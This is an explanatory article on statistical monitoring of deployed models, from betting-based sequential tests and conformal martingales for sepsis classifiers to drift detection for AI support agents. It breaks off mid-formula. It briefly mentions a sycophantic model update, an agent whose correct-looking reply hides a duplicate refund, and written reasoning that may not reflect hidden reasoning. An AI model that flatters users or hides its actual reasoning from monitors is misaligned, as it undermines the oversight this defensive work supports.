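# Statistical monitoring of generative models and AI agents for distribution shift and risk

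## Monitoring a deployed classifier, and the statistics behind it

Statistical monitoring means tracking a machine-learning model after its release and raising an alarm when the evidence of change or harm is strong enough. Developers test a model before release on data they have, but afterwards the population it serves and the instruments that supply its inputs change, and users change their habits because of it. A monitor is a rule for deciding from the incoming data whether to raise an alarm. Statisticians developed much of the theory for factory inspection and for experiments in which data arrive one at a time, settings where someone can count the mistakes.

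A classifier takes an input and predicts one of a few labels, and the true label eventually turns up. Hospitals, for example, use software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The label comes later. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, a patient counts as a case if organ function worsens within a window around a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected if staff take a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics.

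Once the hospital has the labels, it can score each prediction with a loss, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. Risk is the expected loss, which here is the error rate. It can differ a good deal between hospitals, so an error rate measured at one is a poor baseline for another. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, and between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

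The model's alerts may affect the labels used to evaluate it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of a sepsis case, so the model could look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues, who point out this problem, found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, so the effect was probably small at these sites. The count also leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated.

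### Harmless and harmful change

Distribution shift is a change in the probability distribution of the data a system receives or produces. For a classifier, covariate shift is a change only in how often each kind of input occurs, while concept shift is a change in how likely each label is to be correct for a given input.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, illustrate covariate shift and concept shift with an imaginary sepsis predictor whose only input is the patient's age. If the hospital begins to admit more young adults, the inputs shift but accuracy does not suffer, because the training data contained plenty of young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. If it begins to admit patients much older than those in the training data, this is also covariate shift, but the predictions may be badly wrong. A new microbial strain that is especially severe in children would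 cause concept shift. The predictions for children would go wrong even if the patients' ages stayed exactly the same. A monitor that tracked only ages would raise an alarm over the young adults and miss the new strain.

A third pattern, label shift, is a change in how common each label is while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a case where the share of one class fell from 70% to 30%. The two classes were far apart, so a model that had separated them before the shift still did so afterward. When the classes were close enough to overlap, a change in the shares affected the error rate, and whether it rose or fell depended on the starting shares.

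They conclude that the name of a shift is not enough to decide whether to act on it. They call a shift harmful if the risk after deployment exceeds the earlier risk by more than a tolerance the user fixes in advance, and benign otherwise. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 admissions, the later period brought one more missed case among the 11 patients with sepsis and seven more false alerts among the 89 without it. These eight extra errors per 100 admissions make the shift harmful if the tolerance is five percentage points, but benign if it is ten. A hospital that regards a missed case as far worse than a false alert would want a loss that gives missed cases more weight.

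### Why a daily significance test fails

The obvious way to monitor the classifier is to run an ordinary significance test every morning. The test checks for evidence against a null hypothesis, such as "risk is at most 10%". It yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The hospital raises an alarm when the p-value drops below 5%.

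That 5% is the chance of a false alarm in a single test. If each morning's test used only new data and had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%, after two weeks and 95% after 60 days. If the hospital instead tests all the data gathered so far, successive tests share data, so the probability rises more slowly but still approaches 100%. This is because the distance between a running average and the true mean, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and will eventually cross any fixed limit.

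Statisticians have warned against this since at least the 1940s. Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. The warnings had little effect. In a survey they cite of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant. A researcher can at least commit to not checking early, but a monitoring team's job is to keep checking results as data arrive.

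Podkopaev and Ramdas measured how quickly the guarantee fails. They drew sequences of zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6 and computed a textbook lower confidence bound, which should exceed the true mean at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. When they recomputed it as data arrived and counted any failure up to that point, the failure rate soon passed 10%. A bound built with the betting method described below stayed within the limit in both cases.

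Repeated testing also inflates false positives outside machine learning. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect, each tested after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. Conventional p-values produced far too many false positives, while the sequential alternative kept the false positive rate below 5%. For online A/B tests, which compare two versions of a page, *Always Valid Inference* (2015) attributes the problem to dashboards that encourage users to watch a p-value until it becomes significant. *Analysis of Large Scale Web Experiments Using Sequences of Estimators* (2017) calls the error rates under daily checking "wildly inflated".

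One remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. If the first test gets half of it, the second a quarter and so on, the total never exceeds 5%, but by the tenth morning the test must reach a p-value of about 0.00005. Schedules that shrink the shares more slowly are less strict, but they still don't account for how much successive tests overlap. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, bounds corrected this way were looser than the betting bound at every sample size tried. A looser bound lowers a monitor's power, which is the share of real changes it flags.

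A monitor that will run for years also needs different performance measures. Average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. A higher alarm threshold increases both, so making false alarms rarer also makes detection slower. The classic procedure for balancing the two is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total that rises when an observation looks more like the changed state than the normal one and falls otherwise, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes the threshold. Stopping the total at zero prevents a long normal period from building up a negative total that would delay detection of a later change.

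In its textbook form CUSUM requires the analyst to write down the probabilities before and after the change. Few hospitals could do that.

### Testing by betting

Testing by betting drops that requirement. An imaginary bettor stakes money against the null hypothesis, and her wealth measures the evidence against it. She starts with a wealth of 1. Before each observation, she chooses a bet that would not make a profit on average if the null hypothesis were true. The observation settles the bet, and she stakes all her resulting wealth in the next round. She has no reliable way to get rich if the null hypothesis is true, so if she does get rich, it is probably false.

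Take "risk is at most 10%" as the null hypothesis, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. A simple bet, in the form that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, use for any quantity between 0 and 1, multiplies wealth after each observation by

1 + 2 × (loss − 0.1).

Each error multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

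If the true risk is exactly 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 + 0.72 = 1, so the game is fair and her expected wealth stays at 1 however long she plays. If the true risk is 5%, the expected factor is 0.9 and she loses money on average.

If the true risk is 30%, twenty observations will contain about six errors and 14 correct predictions, which bring wealth to 2.8^6 × 0.8^14, or about 21. Logarithms give a more general way to estimate the wait. Each observation adds on average 0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8, or about 0.153, to the logarithm of wealth. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, wealth reaches 20 after roughly 20 observations. The exact average is a few observations longer, because wealth can cross 20 only on an error and usually overshoots it. The wait is shorter if errors come early, and three errors at the very start take wealth to 22.

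The table repeats the calculation for other risks to show what this bet can detect. The "typical" factor is the geometric mean (the exponential of the average logarithm), which gives the average growth per step over a long run.

| True risk | Expected factor | Typical factor | Observations until wealth reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.85 | almost never reaches it |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.91 | at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it |
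| 15% | 1.10 | 0.97 | usually never reaches it |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.03 | about 110 |
| 30% | 1.40 | 1.16 | about 20 |

At a risk of 10%, the expected wealth stays at 1 because a few lucky streaks hold up the average, but the typical bettor slowly goes broke. In the row for 15%, the null hypothesis is false, yet the bettor usually loses because a stake of 2 is too large for such a small advantage. At that stake, she loses money in the long run at any true risk below about 18%. With a stake of 0.5 she would win at 15%, but she would need around 250 observations to reach a wealth of 20.

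Ramdas and colleagues recommend choosing the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a rule that goes back to the physicist John Kelly in 1956. For a known alternative, the best bet multiplies wealth by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the alternative divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. In the 10% game, a stake of 2 multiplies wealth by exactly the likelihood ratio of a 28% error rate against a 10% one, which is why it does so well when the error rate is 30%. If the bettor does not know the alternative, she can estimate it from past observations and adjust the stake as she goes, or divide her money among several stakes at the start. Both are allowed as long as she fixes each stake before she sees the observation it applies to. The stake may lie anywhere between 0 and 10, but at 10 one correct prediction would reduce her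 wealth to zero, and no later evidence could increase it again.

The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It states that if wealth starts at 1, never goes negative and is not expected to grow under the null hypothesis, then the probability that it ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c. For c = 20, that is 5%. To see why, suppose the bettor stops the first time her wealth reaches 20. Her expected final wealth is still at most 1, because no stopping plan makes a fair game profitable. If she reached 20 with a probability above 5%, those occasions alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expectation, which is impossible. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simpler example that in a sequence of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half.

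Unlike the daily significance test, this method keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor to at most 5%, even if the hospital looks at the wealth after every patient and stops whenever it likes. Statisticians call such a procedure anytime-valid. The bound is fairly tight, and its slack comes mainly from wealth jumping past the threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to recover some of that slack. A team that commits in advance to a maximum number of observations can use a threshold below 20 at the same 5%, but may lose the guarantee if it monitors past that number.

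A test martingale is a wealth process that starts at 1, never goes negative and is not expected to grow or shrink if the null hypothesis is true. The wealth in the example is a test martingale when the risk is exactly 10%. When the risk is lower, the wealth is expected to shrink, and the process is called a test supermartingale. An e-process is a more general non-negative measure of evidence, whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever one stops. Ramdas and colleagues describe it as the smallest wealth across many betting games played in parallel, one against each probability distribution that the null hypothesis allows. *Betting on Bets* (2026) notes why this generality is needed: some null hypotheses are so broad that no useful test martingale or supermartingale exists for them, while a useful e-process may. Ville's inequality holds for all three.

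The hospital can also use this betting method to estimate the risk. It runs a separate game against each candidate value of the risk and keeps the values whose bettor has not yet reached 20. These values form a confidence sequence, a range that contains the true risk at all times simultaneously with probability at least 95%. Risk tracking for deployed models uses confidence sequences.

A monitor that has run for a long time can be slow to detect a change, because the bettor must first recover her earlier losses. Suppose the classifier's risk is 5% for the first 100 patients and then jumps to 30%. Five errors and 95 correct predictions have by then reduced the bettor's wealth to about one ten-millionth, and she needs about 125 more observations to reach a wealth of 20. Starting from 1 unit, she would need only 20 observations. Page's floor at zero solves this problem. In the betting version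 that Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, a new bettor starts with 1 unit at every observation, so recent starters have no old losses to recover, and the monitor reports the wealth of the richest bettor.

This also changes the guarantee. With so many games open, one will eventually win by luck, so a threshold of 20 no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. It guarantees only an average run length of at least 20 observations, which is too short for a hospital with hundreds of labels a day. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000. The added delay is modest because wealth grows exponentially. At a true risk of 30%, the same stake takes about 60 observations to reach the higher threshold. Larger rises in risk trigger alarms sooner, and *Sequential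 change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves for a related scheme that the expected delay varies inversely with the size of the rise.

### Exchangeability, conformal p-values and prediction sets

Besides testing a hypothesis about an error rate, a monitor can test whether new observations come from the same source as old ones, without specifying that source. The null hypothesis is then that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Patients listed in order of admission are exchangeable only if the order carries no information, so a winter flu season or a slow ageing of the population would violate the assumption.

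Exchangeability is a very broad null hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues explain that a bettor who sees the raw observations cannot find a bet that is safe under every exchangeable distribution and still increases her wealth under some alternative. One solution is to show her only ranks, which conformal methods provide.

They begin with a calibration set, reference data from before or at deployment, and a nonconformity score, a number that says how unusual an observation looks. For a classifier the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. If the model put 90% on the right answer, the score is 0.1. Suppose nine calibration patients have the scores

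0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.80.

The model gives a new patient a 35% probability of sepsis, and she turns out to have it. Her score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The conformal p-value is the rank of this score among the calibration scores, expressed as a fraction. The numerator is the number of calibration scores at least as large, plus 1 for the new patient, and the denominator is the size of the calibration set plus 1. Only one of the nine calibration scores, 0.80, is at least as large, so the p-value is (1 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.2, which is not unusually small. If the model had given her a 5% probability, her score would have been 0.95 and the p-value (0 + 1)/10 = 0.1.

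If the ten patients are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and a p-value of 0.1 or less occurs at most one time in ten. This holds for any model and any distribution of patients. A badly chosen score makes real anomalies harder to detect, but it does not make false alarms more frequent. With only nine patients in the calibration set, no p-value can fall below 0.1, so a test at the 5% level can never raise an alarm. It takes 19 patients to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01.

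Each p-value also tests only one observation. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that false alarms accumulate over many tests. A hospital that tests 1,000 normal patients at the 5% level should expect about 50. Lowering the level reduces false alarms but also makes real anomalies harder to detect. Conformal test martingales combine the evidence from the whole stream by betting on successive p-values.

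The hospital can also use the p-value before a new patient's label is known. It tries each possible label in turn, computes the p-value the patient would have with that label, and keeps every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level. The labels it keeps form the conformal prediction set. Suppose the level is 0.1, and consider the patient with a 35% predicted probability of sepsis. With the label "sepsis", her score is 0.65 and the p-value is 0.2. With "no sepsis", her score is 0.35, three calibration scores are at least as large, and the p-value is 0.4. Both labels stay in the set, so the prediction is inconclusive. For a patient with a 5% predicted probability, "sepsis" has a p-value of 0.1 and drops out, while "no sepsis" has a p-value of 0.9 and stays.

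A set built this way leaves out the true label only when that label's p-value is 0.1 or less. Under exchangeability this happens at most 10% of the time, so the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%. Prinster and colleagues add that the 90% is an average over the draw of both calibration and new patients. The guarantee does not apply to each patient or age group separately, so a hospital could meet it overall while its sets for children left out the true label far more than 10% of the time.

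## Why generative models and agents are harder to monitor

A generative model produces text, images or other content instead of picking from a short list of labels. An agent is a generative model inside a program that lets the model take actions, such as searching a database or making a payment, and gives it the results. The hospital's monitor needed a loss for every prediction, a label to compute it from, and a calibration set from the same source as the new data. Any of these may be missing for generative models and agents.

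The rest of this section uses an invented example with invented figures. An online shop uses an AI support agent to answer customers by chat. The agent runs on a language model that the shop rents from an outside provider. The shop adds a system prompt (a standing set of instructions), a search function over its policy documents, and two tools, one that looks up orders and one that pays refunds of up to $200. The agent handles 1,000 conversations a day.

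### No agreed loss and few labels

A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The agent could refund the full price, send a new lid or ask for a photo first. A careful employee might do any of these and could word each reply in thousands of ways. The shop has no single right answer to compare the agent's reply with, so it cannot score the reply 0 or 1 as the hospital scored its predictions.

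The shop could instead grade several qualities of the reply. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, list correctness, relevance, faithfulness to the source material, coherence, toxicity and compliance with policy. They add that if the system searches documents before it answers, the search needs a separate grade, because a poor answer may come from a missing document or from misuse of the right one. Each quality gives a different loss, and one loss can fall while another rises. For example, if the agent starts refusing more refunds, compliance may improve while customers get worse help. The hypothesis "risk is at most 10%" is undefined until the shop chooses one of these losses.

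The shop also has to choose what to measure before it knows what will go wrong, because conventional monitors' false-alarm guarantees hold only for a measure fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A narrow measure, such as the share of refunds with the wrong amount, detects that fault quickly but misses false promises about delivery dates. An overall quality grade covers both faults but may change only slightly when either occurs.

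Once the shop has chosen a loss, someone still has to assess the conversations. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 15 report missing labels as a problem. Some labels arrive late or never, and corrective action removes others. For instance, if a supervisor blocks a suspicious refund, the shop may never learn whether the claim was honest.

The bettor can't settle her bets without labels, so her wealth doesn't change until labels arrive. Suppose staff check and label 20 of the agent's 1,000 conversations each day. If the risk jumps to 30%, the bet from the hospital example needs about 20 labels to reach a wealth of 20. Collecting them takes a full day, during which the agent mishandles about 300 customers.

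Customer ratings cost less, but the customers who give them are not a random sample. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites a participant in a practitioner workshop who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Suppose the agent mishandles 5% of conversations, and 40% of the affected customers answer a survey, compared with 5% of the others. About 30% of the answers will then be complaints. A monitor that treated these answers as a random sample would typically raise an alarm after about 20 of them, although the true risk is half the 10% limit.

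Many teams therefore use a proxy score, often a grade from a second language model, called a judge. These grades can be wrong, so some methods use human labels to correct them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with labels from a model. In its test on a question-answering model, adding the model's labels made the alarm come sooner, and a more accurate labelling model gave a tighter bound on the risk. Other teams read the output themselves. Participants in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) said they often monitored generative systems by hand because suitable tools were hard to find.

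### Inputs and systems that keep changing

The shop's customers can write anything, and what they write changes constantly. In January they ask about returning Christmas presents, and when the shop adds a product they ask questions that nobody asked before. Customers also learn from the agent. If mentioning a lawyer seems to speed up refunds, more of them will do it. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how to document such "interpretive drift", meaning changes in users' behaviour that come from using the system.

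This breaks exchangeability, as winter flu does for a hospital, so a sensitive enough test will reject the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The alarm would be correct but of little use to the shop. A sepsis model takes a fixed set of measurements, which staff can compare one by one, but the shop's messages are text, which it must first turn into numbers. How it does so affects which changes a nonconformity score can detect.

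The system can change as well. In the hospital examples, the model stayed the same while the patients or the disease changed. The support agent's provider controls the model, so the probability of each reply to a given prompt can also change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that providers may modify a model to make it safer or cheaper or to suit new infrastructure, "often without notice". The model's name may stay the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates such modifications from the better-studied case in which a provider secretly substitutes another model. A provider that modifies a model may sincerely regard it as unchanged, although customers evaluated a different configuration.

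In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how common such changes are. For more than four months, they sent the same one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models, and compared the probabilities each model gave for the start of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, with none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

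The researchers could not confirm the changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected cases, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The count is therefore rough. It omits small changes, because the rule for flagging a change was strict, and it may include new hardware as well as new models. It also covers only endpoints that return probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach on a large gateway service.

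Providers have confirmed other changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, that made the model noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

A fault can also come from the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes: a lower default amount of reasoning, which the company announced in the product; a bug that deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions; and an instruction to keep replies short. The interface through which other companies use the model was unaffected, so a test of the model alone would have missed all three. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, and at first Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell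 from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems, although a broader set later showed a 3% drop from the length instruction.

This undermines the shop's calibration set. If the shop collected the reference scores before the model changed, a low conformal p-value may reflect new customers, the new model or both. The same ambiguity arises even when the new model is better, so the shop needs a new calibration set whenever it upgrades the agent.

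Even an unchanged agent can answer the same message differently. It may refund the cracked kettle once and ask for a photo the next time. One cause is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the program draws the next token with probability

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where T, the temperature, controls the randomness. If there are two candidates with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and over 99.9% at 0.1.

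Lowering the temperature does not remove all the variation, because the model's token scores also fluctuate. Chauvin and colleagues explain that providers process requests in batches, where the other requests affect the arithmetic, and that successive requests may run on different hardware. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three runs of a benchmark for each of three models. Depending on the model, between 7% and 22% of tasks passed in one run and failed in another. The overall pass rate varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Agents can also vary in the actions they take. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that found between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs, with less consistent agents failing more often.

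If a fixed classifier gives a new answer to an old input, something has changed, but the support agent's replies vary at random, so a single new answer from it is not evidence of change. The shop has to collect many replies and compare their distributions, which takes more work. A bet on the error rate is less affected by this randomness, because risk is already an average over everything random, including the agent's choice of words.

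### The unit of observation and dependence

In the hospital examples, each patient gave one observation, but the support agent's activity has no such obvious unit. The shop could count tokens, steps (single calls to the model or a tool), turns (a customer's message and the reply), runs (complete attempts at a task) or sessions (whole chats). The choice affects what the guarantees mean. If each of the 1,000 daily sessions has five turns, an average run length of 10,000 observations means a false alarm about every two days if the shop counts turns, but about every ten days if it counts sessions.

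The unit also affects which faults monitoring can detect. Naveed and colleagues warn that a correct final response can hide loops, unnecessary tool calls or an unsafe action. For example, the support agent might pay a refund twice and then truthfully tell the customer that it is on its way. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a credit agent that continues to approve 73% of applications but for different reasons, which hostile applicants could exploit. A test on the approval rate would miss this change. *Recursive Governance* proposes tracking the agent's written reasoning as well, but concedes that this is only a proxy, since stable written reasoning does not prove that the hidden reasoning is unchanged.

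Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the Claude Code bug deleted most of the agent's earlier reasoning at every subsequent turn. Users complained that the agent was forgetful and repeated itself. A monitor that graded each reply separately could easily have missed the repetition, because detecting it requires comparing several turns.

A smaller unit gives more observations, but they depend on one another. If the agent misreads an order number in its first reply, the customer's next message will be about the mistake, and the second reply may repeat it. Dependence can also cross sessions. A customer whose claim the agent refused may write three more times, while one who got a refund has no reason to write again. If someone posts a phrase that reliably gets refunds, other customers will copy it. The agent's past behaviour has changed its future inputs, so exchangeability fails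 even if neither the model nor the shop's customers have changed.

The betting test allows some dependence. It requires only that the next bet is not profitable on average, given everything that has happened so far. The guarantee therefore holds if the risk is at most 10% at every turn, given the past, but may fail if 10% is only the overall average. Suppose the agent gets all five turns wrong in one session out of ten and all five right in the others, so its overall error rate is exactly 10%. With the stake from the hospital example, three errors at the start trigger an alarm, so the first session alone has a 10% chance of causing a false one. A good first session reduces wealth to 0.33, but five errors in the next would raise it to 56, again triggering an alarm. The chance of a false alarm within two sessions is therefore 19%, well above the promised 5%.

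Betting once per session would restore the guarantee if the sessions did not affect one another, but it would leave only a fifth as many observations. Zhou and colleagues' method, designed for text and images, also assumes independent observations.

### From single answers to a stream of scores

In June 2026 the statistician Yao Xie proposed a common notation for these problems. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats a deployed language model as a process that unfolds over time, in which each interaction may depend on earlier ones. She writes interaction number t as a triple,

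X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t),

where P_t is the prompt with its context, R_t is the response and U_t is any feedback that follows. For the support agent, P_t might contain the message about the kettle, the earlier turns and the shop's refund policy. R_t is the agent's reply or its request for a refund. U_t is the customer's answer, the result from the refund tool or a later correction by staff.

The response then follows a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on the history up to that point, H_(t−1) = (X_1, …, X_(t−1)):

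R_t ~ Q_t( · | P_t, H_(t−1)).

Because Q_t is a distribution, the same prompt can lead to different replies. Q_t is conditioned on the history, so earlier replies can affect later ones. It also has a subscript t because the distribution itself can change over time, for example when the provider updates the model or the shop edits its system prompt. The prompt P_t can depend on the history too, for example when a customer argues with the last reply.

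A task-specific score reduces each interaction to a number:

S_t = φ_t(X_t, H_(t−1)).

The shop might set S_t to 1 if a refund breaks its policy and 0 otherwise. The function φ_t takes the history as well as the latest interaction, because a second refund for the same kettle looks correct to anyone unaware of the first. The shop monitors the sequence of scores S_1, S_2, … and raises an alarm when a statistic such as the bettor's wealth passes a threshold. The threshold limits false alarms under a reference regime, a period of behaviour that the shop accepts as normal.

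In the textbook model of a change, scores come from one distribution before the change and another after it. Xie suggests that for language models, the relevant change may be in the distribution of the next score given the past. For example, angry messages are common after an agent refuses a refund, but a run of them after it grants refunds would suggest that something is wrong.

In her account, monitoring a deployed system means checking whether its behavior has changed, rather than whether each answer is good. To detect a change, the shop needs only a score that it computes the same way throughout and a reference period to compare it with, whereas judging each reply would require labels that it often lacks. For example, the shop may not know whether 18% is the right share of claims to refund, but it can detect a rise from 18% to 30%.

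That rise could be the result of a faulty batch of kettles, in which case the agent is doing its job. An agent that had paid too many refunds since its first day would not cause an alarm at all. The new question doesn't require a right answer for every message, but it depends more heavily on the reference period, which is hard to choose when customers and software keep changing. It also leaves the problem of defining quality. Xie's examples of possible scores include human corrections and error rates for particular groups of users, and both require somebody to decide what an error is. She says that no single score suits every system, and she leaves the choice to the people who run each one. Her article is a position paper without experiments.

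### Five answers to what a monitor should track

Researchers have made that choice in five main ways. Zhou and colleagues monitor the text that a system receives or produces for any change. In the shop's case, this could detect a new kind of complaint that nobody had thought to measure, but it could also flag the January returns.

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue for tracking risk instead. The shop would then ignore the January returns as long as the agent handled them well, but it would need labels or a trustworthy proxy for the labels.

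Prinster and colleagues' method adjusts to mild shifts and raises an alarm when the adjustment fails. If the new messages were a different mix of familiar kinds, the shop could give more weight to the messages in its calibration set that resemble them. An alarm would mean that no such reweighting could account for the messages the agent was now receiving.

Chauvin and colleagues send the same prompt repeatedly. If a shop did this with a fixed set of test messages, changes in what its customers write wouldn't affect the comparison, so a change in the replies would point to the model or the software around it. But the test messages might not resemble real customer messages.

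The last approach is to monitor each run of the agent while it is in progress, to stop a bad refund before the money leaves the account. An alarm about last week's average comes too late to do this. With this approach, a false alarm interrupts a run that would have ended well.

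## The case for detecting any change in the data

A shop that cannot predict how its support agent will fail could compare this week's conversations with those from a period when it was satisfied with the agent. The shop could then detect the agent making false promises about delivery dates or citing a returns policy abolished last year, even if it had never thought to measure either. This comparison can raise an alarm before staff have graded any replies.

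The argument has some force even where someone can count the errors. The shop approved the agent after trying it on particular conversations, and those trials are evidence about new conversations only if the new ones resemble the old. Once the stream stops resembling the reference data, the shop loses its grounds for trusting the agent, whether or not the agent has become worse. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) start from a similar point in *Retrain or not retrain*. Most machine learning assumes that all data come independently from one distribution, so they propose testing that assumption for as long as a model is in use and retraining the model when the assumption fails the test.

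### From a score to an alarm

Their tool is the conformal test martingale, which tracks the wealth from betting on successive conformal p-values. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) reports that Ho first used it to find when a change occurred, in 2005.

The monitor gives each observation a nonconformity score and turns the score into a p-value. The hospital patient with a score of 0.65 had a p-value of (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, because one of the nine calibration scores was higher and she counted as 1. Vovk and colleagues replace the 1 for the new patient with a random number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.5, her p-value is (1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.15. Her score then joins the calibration scores, so the divisor for the next patient is 11. If the data are exchangeable, these two rules make the p-values independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

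Before each p-value appears, the bettor chooses a number e, which may be −1, 0 or 1. The p-value then multiplies her wealth by

1 + e(p − 0.5).

With e = −1, she bets on small p-values, which come from observations with unusually high scores. A p-value of 0.15 multiplies her wealth by 1.35, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, p averages 0.5 and the expected factor is 1, so her wealth is a test martingale and again has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and raising a false alarm.

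This bet is cautious because the factor cannot exceed 1.5, which it reaches only at p = 0. Seven such observations in a row bring the bettor's wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so even the most drastic change takes at least eight observations to trigger the alarm at 20. Vovk and colleagues use a threshold of 100, for a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, which takes at least 12 observations to reach. A milder change that lowers the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.4 typically takes about 50 observations to bring her wealth to 20.

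She does not know in advance whether a change will push the scores up or down. In the strategy that Vovk and colleagues call the Simple Jumper, she therefore divides her money equally among three accounts, one for each value of e. At each step she takes 1% from each account and splits the total equally among the three. This lets an account that has lost almost everything recover when its kind of bet starts to pay.

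They tested this on a public dataset of wines with quality ratings. They trained models to predict the ratings of white wines, ran the monitor on 1,000 more white wines and then switched to red. Over 1,000 repetitions, with the signed prediction error as the score, the median delay was 55 red wines for a small neural network and 70 for a random forest. When they ignored the sign of the error, the delays rose to 88 and 222. For a third type of model, the delay rose from 156 to 720, and at least a quarter of those runs never raised an alarm. All of these monitors had the same false-alarm guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't show how well a score detects a particular change.

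### Changes that come late

While nothing changes, a bettor who uses the Simple Jumper typically loses about 0.4% of her wealth per observation, so she has about 2% of it left after 1,000 normal observations. Vovk and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of a million normal observations each, and the median final wealth was 10^−1720. Even if every p-value after that were zero, she would need almost 9,800 more observations to reach a wealth of 100.

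The remedy, as before, is to start a new bettor with 1 unit at every observation. CUSUM watches the richest of them, while the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which dates from the 1960s, adds up the wealth of them all. If L_n is the factor by which observation n multiplies everyone's money, the total is

M_n = L_n × (M_(n−1) + 1), with M_0 = 0.

The 1 is the new bettor's money. If the total is 4 and the next factor is 1.3, the new total is 1.3 × (4 + 1) = 6.5. The monitor stores only the total, however many bettors have joined.

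Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, worked out what such a total guarantees in general. They define an e-detector as a non-negative process M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

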